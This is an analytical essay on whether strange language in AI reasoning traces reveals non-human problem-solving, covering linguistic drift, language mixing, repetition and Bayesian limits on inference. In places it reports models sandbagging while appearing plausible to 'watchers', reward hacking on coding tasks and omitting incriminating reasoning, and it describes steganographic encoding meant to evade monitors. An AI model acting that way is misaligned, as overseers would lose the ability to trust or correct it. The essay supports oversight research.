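# Whether Odd Language in AI Reasoning Traces Shows Non-Human Thinking

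## Reasoning traces and the odd language found in them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Most of this text reads like someone working through a problem on paper, but some passages drop verbs, use common English words in senses that no dictionary gives, switch to Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence, or repeat the same word for many lines. AI safety researchers read traces to find out what a model is doing and why, so they have argued a good deal about what this odd language shows about how the models solve problems.

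### How a model comes to write a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a Chinese character. The software runs the network on all the tokens so far, and each run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one token, usually with some randomness (a setting called temperature controls how much), and adds it to the end of the text. It repeats this for each new token, so a trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 passes.

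One pass can do only a limited amount of computation, because the network has a fixed number of layers and each layer runs once. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this limit to multiplying 8,734 by 6,892 in one's head. Most people can work out the first partial product, 17,468, but forget it while they work out the next one, 786,060. Writing the number down means they don't have to remember it. In the same way, a model that has written "17,468" into its trace can read the number back in every later pass. The essay credits anonymous posters on the forum 4chan with discovering, in late 2020, that OpenAI's GPT-3 could solve maths problems it had just failed if they asked it to show its work. Nye and colleagues (2021) and Wei and colleagues (2022) then developed the technique into a research method.

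Developers now train models to do this without the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the final result.

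Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem with a known solution. Each attempt is a trace followed by an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common family of algorithms then compares each attempt with the group. In its simplest form the comparison is $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$, where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average over the eight. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the failures, applying the same number to all tokens within an attempt. As 1a3orn (2025) puts it in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, everything the model did in a successful attempt becomes slightly more likely. The calculation does not depend on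 whether a sentence is grammatical, which language it is in, or whether a person could follow it.

Developers often depart from that pure case. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model, R1-Zero, with an additional reward for a set format. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, although this slightly reduced performance. Other departures were accidental. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the automated graders that set the reward had access to the traces, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, and Anthropic made the same mistake with several of its Claude models. Grading may therefore be part of the reason a trace is tidy.

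### Five kinds of odd language

Ordinary reasoning traces are dull. When Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, asked DeepSeek V3.2 for code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the trace listed a wheel radius and the distance between the wheels, then continued, "Let's start by setting up the SVG." A reader can follow every line, but even a trace like this is not a transcript of the network's workings. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati warned in Science News that people have read too much human thought into R1-Zero's output.

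Readers can still understand most clipped sentences. *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, examines how V3.2's traces changed from beginning to end as it worked on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Early sentences were nearly complete. Later ones lost their verbs and some of their spaces, and the animals' names were shortened to abbreviations such as "Dg" for dog and "Fs" for fish. Two crude counts showed that, at every temperature, forms of the verb "to be" became rarer and more punctuation marks had no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4". OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, also clips its sentences. In a test that forbade it to use code for a calculation, it concluded, "Better abide by 'don't write code'".

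Ordinary words in private senses are harder to spot, because the sentence around them is normal English. In an o3 trace quoted by 1a3orn, the model considers underperforming on a test on purpose and writes, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests." The watchers are whoever may be checking the model's work. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found "scoreboard" and "aggregator" used similarly, for grading or oversight outside the test's scenario. These uses became more common as training went on. The model also wrote "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. The name came up more often than "OpenAI" across five test environments. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive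 manual review to find such terms, which suggests that a casual reader would miss others.

Language mixing is the easiest kind of odd language to count. V3.2 sometimes uses the Chinese word 至少, "at least", in an English line where it makes sense. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured the habit in a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016% rate for GPT-5; the rate for a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%. The measure misses switches between languages that share the Latin alphabet, so these figures are minimums. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into loops. The habit is widespread. *Think Multilingual,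 Not Harder* (2026) assembled 7,000 language-mixing traces from 15 models, covering 18 languages and 10 scripts. In a larger set of more than 80,000 traces, switches that kept the meaning accurate were associated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones, though this correlation doesn't show whether switching helps or hurts.

The model o3 became notorious for repeating words. The most quoted phrase, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", comes from a study of scheming that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025. Elsewhere in that study, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", then "Let's step back", and returns to the task. Punctuation can also repeat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published extracts from GPT-5's traces, in which a commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed rows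 of dots, nearly all in blocks of exactly 16.

To find words of this kind, the scheming study compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text and picked out the extreme cases. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* pointed out that "overshadow" reached up to 60,000 times its web rate. A ratio like this depends heavily on how rare the word is to begin with. If a word occurs once in ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate is six words in every thousand, which is clearly abnormal but still a small part of the text. The unusual words were more common on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in the tests for scheming, so they are not specific to deception.

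The most extreme examples are random strings, or "token soup". An R1 trace on a chemistry question, quoted in a paper by the researcher Jozdien, contains the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Assuming that the words have private meanings would not obviously make this intelligible. Some users blame badly configured servers for R1's token soup, though Jozdien disputes this. Training can produce something similar under controlled conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports on models that were trained to imitate R1 and then trained further on maths. Several set-ups, especially those with a high temperature, gave high accuracy together with nonsensical tokens in the trace.

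### Which models write this way

The oddness varies a good deal from one family of models to another.

| Models | What readers of the traces report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Clipped sentences, private senses, long repetitions |
| OpenAI GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Much of o3's vocabulary, in extracts that METR published |
| OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | Frequent words in non-Latin scripts |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero and R1 | Mixed languages in R1-Zero; random strings in some R1 traces, with the cause in dispute |
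| DeepSeek V3.2 | Clipped sentences, abbreviations, occasional Chinese |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Ordinary English |

People who have read many traces disagree about how widespread the odd language is across models. Jozdien, replying to a question under 1a3orn's post, said that R1 and xAI's Grok 4 were odd and Alibaba's QwQ less so, and believed that only Anthropic's models were free of it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebrist, in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, treats OpenAI as the exception, saying that o3 at its worst is far stranger than anything from Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek or half a dozen other developers, including models more capable than o3. Both judgements rest largely on personal reading, and the two writers may be using different thresholds. For example, a fluent trace with a few stray Chinese words is odd by a strict standard but looks normal next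 to "disclaim disclaim".

OpenAI's models do not show a clear trend either. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively easier to read. But METR's extracts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still contain "marinade" and "illusions", two words o3 used often, and script mixing rose sharply with GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's main worry about the traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is what they leave out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's traces are often shorter and more often empty or nearly so. OpenAI ruled out changes to the architecture as the cause and linked the shift to Astra's ability to do tasks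 without first writing out the steps. It found no evidence of steganography, which is reasoning hidden in code beneath innocent-looking text. These findings concern how much a trace reveals, which can be very little even when the trace is in normal English.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anyone can run DeepSeek's open models and read every token, but the developers of closed models seldom release raw traces, and independent evaluators cannot always publish what they saw. Sato, answering questions about METR's report on GPT-5, listed "some longer reasoning trace extracts" among the material that METR had redacted. The published extracts tend to be the striking ones. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disputed how much this distorts the picture. 1a3orn first guessed that readers were seeing something like the strangest one in a thousand. After another commenter cited the figures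 for "overshadow" and "Redwood", 1a3orn conceded that the odd words are very common in o3 but maintained that the published passages were still selected. A co-author of the scheming study later objected that the paper had nearly always included randomly chosen examples alongside the selected ones. The word counts are good evidence that o3's vocabulary is unusual in general, but they don't measure how strange a typical page of its reasoning is.

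There are three competing explanations for the odd language. One is that training for right answers has led models to solve problems in ways that people do not, and the text looks strange because the reasoning is strange. Another is that the models reason in steps a person could follow and only the way of writing them down has changed, much as a stranger's lecture notes can be unreadable even when every idea in them is familiar. The third is that some of the text plays no part in the reasoning, and the model would do about as well without it. Different explanations may fit different passages, since a single o3 trace can contain a clipped sentence about "watchers" and, a few lines later, a dozen repetitions of "disclaim".

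## Four things that can be non-human: notation, concepts, procedure and mechanism

Someone who calls a model's thinking non-human may be referring to any of four things. Notation is the system of signs that records the reasoning steps, such as English, algebra or a private code. Concepts are the distinctions the steps rely on, such as "before", "next to" and "contradiction". A procedure is the ordered steps that lead from the problem to the answer, whatever notation records them. The mechanism is the computation inside the network that produces each token. Explanations of odd language disagree about which of these has changed, so choosing between them depends largely on whether one can change without the others.

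A new word doesn't always express a new concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*) where English has only "blue". English speakers can still see the difference and describe it as "light blue" and "dark blue". Similarly, when o3 writes "watchers" for whoever may be checking its work, it is using the word in an unfamiliar way for a familiar concept.

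### One puzzle, four traces

Suppose five events took place on one day: a concert, a drill, a lecture, a match and a parade. The drill was third. The match came straight after the lecture. The parade came before the concert but was not first. Each of the four traces below works out the order of the events.

| Version | What the solver writes |
|---|---|
| Elimination in plain English | The drill is third. The lecture and the match are neighbours, so they are either first and second or fourth and fifth. If they were fourth and fifth, the parade and the concert would be first and second, and the parade would have to be first, which it isn't. So the order is lecture, match, drill, parade, concert. |
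| Elimination in shorthand | D3. LM 12 or 45. 45 → PC 12 → P first, no. So LMDPC. |
| Elimination in private words | Harbour 3. Lantern-velvet 12 or 45. 45, copper-thistle 12, copper 1, overboard. Lantern velvet harbour copper thistle. |
| Listing in plain English | Here are all 120 orders of the five events (the list follows). The drill is third in 24 of them. The match comes straight after the lecture in four of those. The parade is earlier than the concert in two of the four, and it is not first in only one: lecture, match, drill, parade, concert. |

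All three elimination traces record the same steps. The solver fixes the drill, finds the two places where the lecture and the match could go, tries one of them, hits a contradiction and takes the other. In the private-word version, five nouns stand for the five events and "overboard" marks the contradiction. This version looks a lot like o3's stranger traces, but anyone can follow it with a glossary of those six words.

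The listing trace is in normal English, but the solver's procedure is unusual for a person. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and almost nobody would write them all out by hand to solve a puzzle this easy. A reader who judged by style would pick the private-word trace as the alien one, although only the listing trace solves the puzzle in a way people normally wouldn't.

The mechanism can vary too. The plain-English elimination could come from a person, from a ten-line program that prints the stored text, or from a network that was trained on the puzzle and recalled the answer before writing any steps. In one sense every language model has a non-human mechanism, because it multiplies large matrices and has no biological neurons. This is as true of a model that writes flawless English as of o3, so odd language isn't needed to establish it.

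Concepts are harder to isolate, because a new concept usually makes new steps possible. A solver might treat the lecture and the match as one block and the parade and the concert as another, with the drill between the two blocks. That leaves only two arrangements, and one of them breaks a clue. The elimination traces don't use the concept of a block, though it would shorten the work. A person can pick up this concept in a second or two. It is much harder to say whether a model could rely on a concept that a person could not pick up at all.

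### Same answers and same steps

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels, which separate what the system computes from how it does so. One of his examples was a cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. It adds, and addition suits a shop because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits and the rule for carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be cogs or transistors.

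All four traces are the same at Marr's top level, since they reach the same order from the same clues. His middle level covers notation, concepts and procedure together, because the choice of representation limits the choice of algorithm, as Roman numerals show. Splitting that level is useful for odd traces, though. Otherwise the difference between the plain and private-word eliminations, which is only one of vocabulary, would fall at the same level as the difference between elimination and listing. Mechanism, as defined here, sits a little above Marr's hardware level, because the same network performs the same computation on chips from different manufacturers.

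Philosophers of psychology call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same answers to the same problems, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those answers by the same procedure. Jerry Fodor used the distinction in *Psychological Explanation* (1968) to argue that a program could match a person's answers perfectly without explaining how the person reached them. By this standard, a solver that eliminates and one that lists are only weakly equivalent.

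Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), made strong equivalence the test for a computer model of the mind. Nobody can watch the steps in someone's head, so he looked for indirect evidence, such as processing time. If two systems follow the same procedure, problems that take one longer should also take the other longer, even if one system is a thousand times faster overall. In the puzzle, a sixth event would lengthen the list from 120 orders to 720, and a seventh would lengthen it to 5,040. Elimination with similar clues would need only a few extra steps. A silent solver that took six times as long with a sixth event would probably be listing the orders.

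Pylyshyn pointed out that step counts are comparable only if both systems have the same basic operations, which he called their functional architecture. A machine that multiplies in one operation will show a different pattern of times from one that has to add repeatedly, even if both follow the same procedure. He also noted that timings can reflect what people believe about the task. People who imagine looking from one point on a map to another may take longer when the points are farther apart only because they know that real looking would take longer. Researchers can make the same comparison with reasoning models by counting tokens instead of seconds, but the models' basic operations certainly differ from a person's.

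### When two procedures are the same

Strong equivalence requires the same procedure, and it isn't obvious when two procedures are the same. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition that would settle the question for computer programs. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no such definition exists.

The main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. With 48 and 18, one version divides and keeps the remainder: 48 divided by 18 leaves 12, 18 divided by 12 leaves 6, and 12 divided by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Another version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger. The pair becomes 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. A variant of the division method replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The nearest multiple of 18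 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6 divides 18, so it finishes in two steps and never produces 12.

There are good arguments that the subtraction and division versions differ. Subtraction is slower, and a child who hasn't learned to divide can still do it. But mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm and usually teach the division version, even though Euclid subtracted. Whether they differ also depends on the level of description. On a very simple machine that stores numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two programs disappears.

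Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on what someone wants them for. A programmer who is short of memory will count two programs as different if one stores an intermediate result and the other recalculates it each time. A mathematician who needs the method for a proof cares only about the idea behind it. The same steps also work on polynomials, with a polynomial's degree replacing a number's size. This is a fairly clear case of a procedure that stays the same while the concepts change, although Blass and colleagues consider even this debatable.

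Small changes to a procedure can also add up to a new one. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, picks one item as a pivot and separates the rest into smaller and larger items. Some programmers improve the pivot by taking the middle value of three items. Increasing the sample from three to five hardly seems to create a new algorithm, nor does increasing it from five to seven. But if the sample grows to include the whole list, finding the middle value is practically as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the result quicksort. Training also changes a model in small steps, so there may be no particular point at which a new procedure replaced the old one.

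Blass and colleagues are more definite about notation. They hold that a reasonable renaming of the terms in a program doesn't change the algorithm. By that rule, writing "harbour" for the drill doesn't change the elimination procedure. They allow an exception for absurdly long names. If every name had the whole of *War and Peace* attached, the computer would have to do real work just to tell the names apart.

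Others have tried to give Shore what he wanted. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which takes its title from an older paper, defines a metric, so algorithms can differ by degrees. Both approaches may be useful, but a record of steps still depends on what counts as one step.

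There are two obvious ways to define a step for a language model. At the coarse grain, a step is something the model writes, such as "LM 12 or 45". At the fine grain, it is part of the computation within a forward pass. A model and a person may write the same line even though the network arrives at it in a way that has no counterpart in the person's head. The person probably couldn't explain how they arrived at it either. Someone who writes "so they are either first and second or fourth and fifth" has just noticed it, and that line gives about as much detail as they can report. It is therefore fair to compare a trace with a person's written working, as long as the conclusions apply only to the coarse grain.

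Procedure and mechanism are connected, however. One forward pass can do only a limited amount of work, so a long enough procedure must leave some mark in the text. But the text doesn't always record the computation it supports. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, cites an experiment in which models did better with a trace of only meaningless filler tokens. The extra positions gave the network room for parallel computation, although the text recorded none of it.

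### Encoded reasoning and alien concepts

Schulz is mainly interested in whether a person or another model can monitor a trace for signs of danger. He uses "encoded reasoning" for cases where a model uses its trace to think but a monitor cannot see what it is thinking. He divides these cases into three forms. In linguistic drift, the model develops a new language or a new way of expressing ideas. In steganography, the model hides its reasoning in innocent-looking text, for instance in the choice between two synonyms. In alien reasoning, the language is normal but the concepts and heuristics are so unfamiliar that experts cannot follow them.

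A trace contains steganography if the reader can't tell that it holds something they don't understand. If they can tell, and would understand the reasoning if the model explained it as clearly as possible, the trace shows linguistic drift. If even the clearest explanation wouldn't help, the reasoning is alien. These forms can overlap, since a model could hide alien reasoning inside an innocent-looking text.

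Schulz set up public prediction markets on when each form will appear in a leading model, with rules that are stricter than the descriptions of the forms. A behaviour counts only if deleting every instance of it would hurt the model's performance. It must also arise in ordinary training, without special prompting, and be common either in general or in a particular field. For alien reasoning, the model must also use the trace itself in a way that experts can't follow. It isn't enough that experts don't understand what happens within a single forward pass.

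These conditions rule out much of what looks strange. Common abbreviations and switches between languages do not count as linguistic drift, so neither the shorthand elimination nor DeepSeek V3.2's use of 至少 would qualify. A dozen repetitions of "disclaim" would qualify as encoded reasoning only if o3 did worse without them. The private-word elimination comes closer to qualifying, and it could still count even if a reader with enough similar traces worked out the vocabulary. Schulz gives o3's unusual terminology as an example of linguistic drift. But in October 2025 he wrote that nobody had shown current models encoding their reasoning to a significant degree unless researchers had instructed or trained them to.

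The category of alien reasoning is less precise than it first appears. Schulz compares it to a layperson reading a proof in highly abstract mathematics, but human mathematicians wrote the proof and others can check it. The market rules are better on this point because they refer to experts, but they leave open how long the experts may spend on the problem and whether they may study first. People hardly ever solve puzzles the way the model does in the listing trace, but everyone can follow its reasoning. It therefore isn't alien in Schulz's sense, which concerns what a monitor can understand rather than what people usually do.

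Pierucci and colleagues look for unfamiliar concepts inside the network, whether or not they appear in the trace. They write $M$ for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. They call the members of the remainder, $X = M \setminus H$, xeno-representations. A new combination of familiar ideas doesn't qualify. For example, anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is.

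Suppose one feature inside a network responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call this "expectation violation", but the network's distinction could be narrower or more exact and match no human concept. To support the claim that a feature has no human equivalent, researchers would have to find the same structure repeatedly, show that altering it changes what the model computes or does, and find that every attempt to say what it means gives weak or unstable results.

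That last requirement doesn't separate a concept that people cannot have from one that nobody has described yet, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. They also argue mathematically that possible distinctions outnumber possible descriptions. For a system with $N$ internal states, there are $2^N$ ways to pick out some of the states and leave the rest. With only 300 states, that is more than $10^{90}$, far too many for anyone to describe one by one. But the same calculation applies to a combination lock with 300 settings. Pierucci and colleagues say that most of these divisions are arbitrary and that the network does not use them, so the argument shows only that xeno-representations are possible.

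Researchers who look inside networks have mostly found familiar concepts, such as refusal, truth and sentiment. Pierucci and colleagues reply that the methods are biased, since researchers usually start from a human label and search for something that matches it. This is a fair reason to think the findings may be incomplete, but it isn't evidence that models have unfamiliar concepts. Traces are a poor place to look for such concepts, because a model could use a xeno-representation while writing fluent English, and o3's private words may stand for ordinary ideas.

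### When a change of notation changes the procedure

Notation looks harmless in the puzzle because each private word replaces exactly one ordinary word. Numerals are a harder case. For example, to add 16 and 27 with Arabic numerals, most people add 6 and 7 to get 13, write the 3, carry the 1 and get 43. With Roman numerals, they can simply pool the symbols in XVI and XXVII to get XXXVVIII, then trade VV for X to get XXXXIII, or XLIII in the modern style. The Roman method doesn't require remembering that 6 and 7 make 13, but it involves handling more symbols.

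The difference is greater in multiplication. To multiply 735 by 278, a schoolchild multiplies 735 by 8, by 70 and by 200, lines up 5,880, 51,450 and 147,000 in columns, and adds them to get 204,330. Each digit's position shows which power of ten it stands for, so lining up the numbers puts the digits that need to be added in the same column. DCCXXXV × CCLXXVIII has no such columns, so someone who had only Roman numerals would need a different procedure.

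Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, explain such effects by analysing numerals at four levels: their dimensions, the way each dimension is represented, the base, and the symbols. An Arabic numeral has two dimensions, the shapes of its digits and their positions. Each level affects numerical tasks differently. Replacing the ten digits with ten other shapes would change only the symbols, and long multiplication would work as before once people had learned the new shapes, but removing position would take away something the procedure depends on. Zhang and Norman also argue that a task like multiplication uses information both in the head and on the page, so changing what is on the page can change the task.

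The four things may therefore not always vary independently. Replacing one sign with another leaves the procedure unchanged, but a notation that organises the information differently may change it. If the solver of the puzzle draws five boxes in a row and writes D in the middle one, they can see that a pair of neighbours fits only to the left or to the right, without having to reason it out. In a language model, a trace in shorthand may also have fewer tokens, which gives the network fewer passes in which to compute, so the computation could differ even if the written steps are the same.

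### Which people count as human-like

People can use different procedures to get the same answer to the same problem. Children in parts of Asia learn to calculate on the Japanese soroban, an abacus on which each column has one bead worth five and four unit beads worth one each. When a beginner adds 4 to 7, the ones column has only two free unit beads, so the standard move is to add one bead in the tens column and take away 6 by removing the five-bead and one unit bead. This leaves 11. Someone who learned arithmetic from a table of sums would remember that 7 and 4 make 11.

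With practice, users can put the real abacus away and move the beads of an imagined one. Frank and Barner studied children in India who had learned this technique, and report in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012) that the children appear to split the imagined abacus into columns to hold it in visual working memory, which stores what a person is picturing from moment to moment. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, a philosophical paper on the technique, gives the example of Priyanshi Somani, who won the Mental Calculation World Cup in 2010. The addition round had ten questions, each a sum of ten ten-digit numbers, and competitors had less than three minutes to answer them all.

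Most adults could not do this, and many would find a written record of the bead movements baffling. Yet nobody would call Somani's reasoning non-human. If a language model added numbers by the same bead movements, it would be strongly equivalent to her and only weakly equivalent to most people reading its trace.

Whether a procedure is human-like therefore depends on the standard of comparison. A psychologist modelling how typical adults do sums would call the mental abacus atypical, and would say the same of listing 120 orders. Someone checking a model's work can use a looser standard, because they need only a procedure that a person could learn to follow. The abacus and the list both meet that standard, and so does the elimination in private words once someone supplies the glossary. A step or concept that no amount of teaching could convey would fail it. The feature shared by a deceptive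 promise and a deceptive cadence might be an example if it existed, but for now it is only a thought experiment.

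## The argument from odd style to non-human thinking

Written out in full, the argument that odd traces reveal non-human thinking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model's trace departs from the way people write.
2. The trace is where the model does its reasoning.
3. The best explanation of the departure is that the model solves problems by a procedure people don't use.
4. Therefore, the model's procedure is non-human.

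The argument is worth making only if its conclusion is about procedure. The model's mechanism is non-human regardless of how its traces are written, and a conclusion about notation would only repeat the premise that the language is odd.

### Objections and replies

o3's reasoning is easy to tell apart from a newspaper article, but that may be the wrong comparison. The scheming study by Apollo and OpenAI measured odd words against general web text, most of which people wrote for others to read. Notes that people write for themselves also drop verbs and use private abbreviations. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody's notes contain a dozen repetitions of "disclaim". That is probably true, but people's thoughts might be that repetitive. Adele Lopez, commenting on 1a3orn's typology of strange traces, described an inner monologue that includes chanting "math math math" to get into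 the right frame of mind. Some traces clearly differ from human writing, but nobody has word counts for inner speech to compare them with.

The idea that the reasoning happens in the trace is more contentious. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* even to the term "reasoning traces", because it implies that the text resembles the steps a person might take. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that traces improve performance but argues that their meaning need not match the computation. It speculates that the extra tokens work like additions to the prompt, which make a right answer more likely without being steps towards it. In that case a trace, whether odd or plain, would not be a record of the model's reasoning.

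One reply is that a calculation too long for one forward pass has to leave its intermediate results somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place. There is also evidence that a trace's content is connected to the model's behavior. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model that sometimes cheated at coding tasks. The researchers caught about 60% of the most widespread kinds of cheating when they looked only at the code, and 95% when they also read the traces. But the traces helped because the model often wrote things like "let's hack" in plain English. The experiment doesn't show that unreadable passages are connected to behavior in the same way, which the argument requires.

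Even if all the text helps the model reach its answer, a non-human procedure may not be the best explanation of its style. 1a3orn lists six other possible causes. A model might develop a more efficient language, keep useless words that happened to accompany success, write filler to get unstuck, hide its thoughts from overseers, drift at random, or produce garbled text when two learned habits conflict. 1a3orn gives human parallels for most of these, such as an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks from a winning game, or a distracted person who puts the cereal in the fridge. A model could do any of the six while solving problems by familiar steps.

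The best reply is that a model with a more efficient language might well use it to take new steps, since a notation that organises information differently can change the procedure, as positional numerals did for multiplication. Jozdien looked for signs of this in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. If illegible text were a more powerful way to think, traces that contain it should do better than legible ones, but the correlation between legibility and performance was close to zero. Removing the illegible text did lower performance, so the models were getting some use from it. The near-zero correlation counts against a superior private language but doesn't rule one out, because it could hide a benefit if models write illegibly mainly on harder questions.

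The best available explanation can also still be probably false. With seven explanations available, for example, the best could have a probability of only 30%.

### Why the argument fails as a deduction

We can't avoid ranking explanations by deducing from an odd trace that a model's procedure is non-human. Even if a model with a non-human procedure always writes an odd trace, a model with a human-like procedure might write one too. The deduction therefore commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when a burst pipe could also have wet it.

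In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find the same fallacy in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. Researchers observe that a network's behaviour or internal activity correlates with human data and infer that the network does what people do. Guest and Martin argue that this gets the relationship backwards. A network that did what people do would match the human data, but so could a network that works quite differently.

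Their example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening one won't reveal how the other works. Someone who relied on the resemblance might conclude that digital clocks need winding because clockwork clocks do. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the fact that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

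Guest and Martin criticise inferences from a match, whereas the argument about odd traces starts from a mismatch. It assumes that if a model solved problems as people do, its trace would read like human writing. Since the trace doesn't, it concludes that the model doesn't solve problems as people do. This form of argument, modus tollens, is valid, and Guest and Martin accept it for human data in general, because a network that did what people do would match the data, so a mismatch counts against it. With traces, the problem is the initial assumption. A clock could have unfamiliar symbols on its face and ordinary clockwork inside. Similarly, the private-word solution to the puzzle about five events reads like nonsense, yet it follows steps that anyone might use.

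Researchers don't treat mismatches consistently. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often in ways people can't see, so that a network misclassifies it, for example by labeling an obvious photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Guest and Martin point out that researchers who take a match as proof of human-like vision seldom take such a failure as disproof. They usually conclude that the network needs different training or a different design. This may be sensible in a particular case, but if researchers count every match as evidence and dismiss every mismatch, no result can refute the claim. Readers of traces could make the same mistake by treating fluent passages as human-like reasoning and odd ones as glitches, or the opposite mistake by treating odd passages as alien reasoning and fluent ones as a disguise.

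### Odd style as evidence

Odd style can still be evidence even though it isn't proof. Let $N$ stand for a non-human procedure, $H$ for a human-like one and $S$ for odd style. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives:

$$\frac{P(N \mid S)}{P(H \mid S)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid N)}{P(S \mid H)}$$

The left side is the odds that the procedure is non-human after someone sees the odd trace. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The last is the Bayes factor, which is the rate of odd style among non-human procedures divided by the rate among human-like ones. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

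Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain scans. They often see activity in a region that earlier studies linked to a mental process, and conclude that the process is taking place. Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this reverse inference and tests it on Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, the region was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language (166 of 869) and 8.5% of those that did not (199 of 2,353). That gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, and by a common convention a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language should raise this to 69% on seeing the activity.

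Ignoring this can lead to silly conclusions. In 2011 *The New York Times* published an opinion piece, "You Love Your iPhone. Literally.", that relied on activity in the insular cortex. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter that several mental processes can activate this region and that studies of decision making link it more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

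Poldrack notes that the same limit applies to inferences from any observable data, including behaviour, so it applies to traces. Nobody has measured the probabilities for traces, so the numbers below are illustrative.

| | Odd style as strong evidence | Odd style as nearly worthless evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a non-human procedure beforehand | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of odd style if the procedure is non-human | 60% | 60% |
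| Chance of odd style if the procedure is human-like | 3% | 50% |
| Bayes factor | 20 | 1.2 |
| Probability of a non-human procedure afterwards | 83% | 23% |

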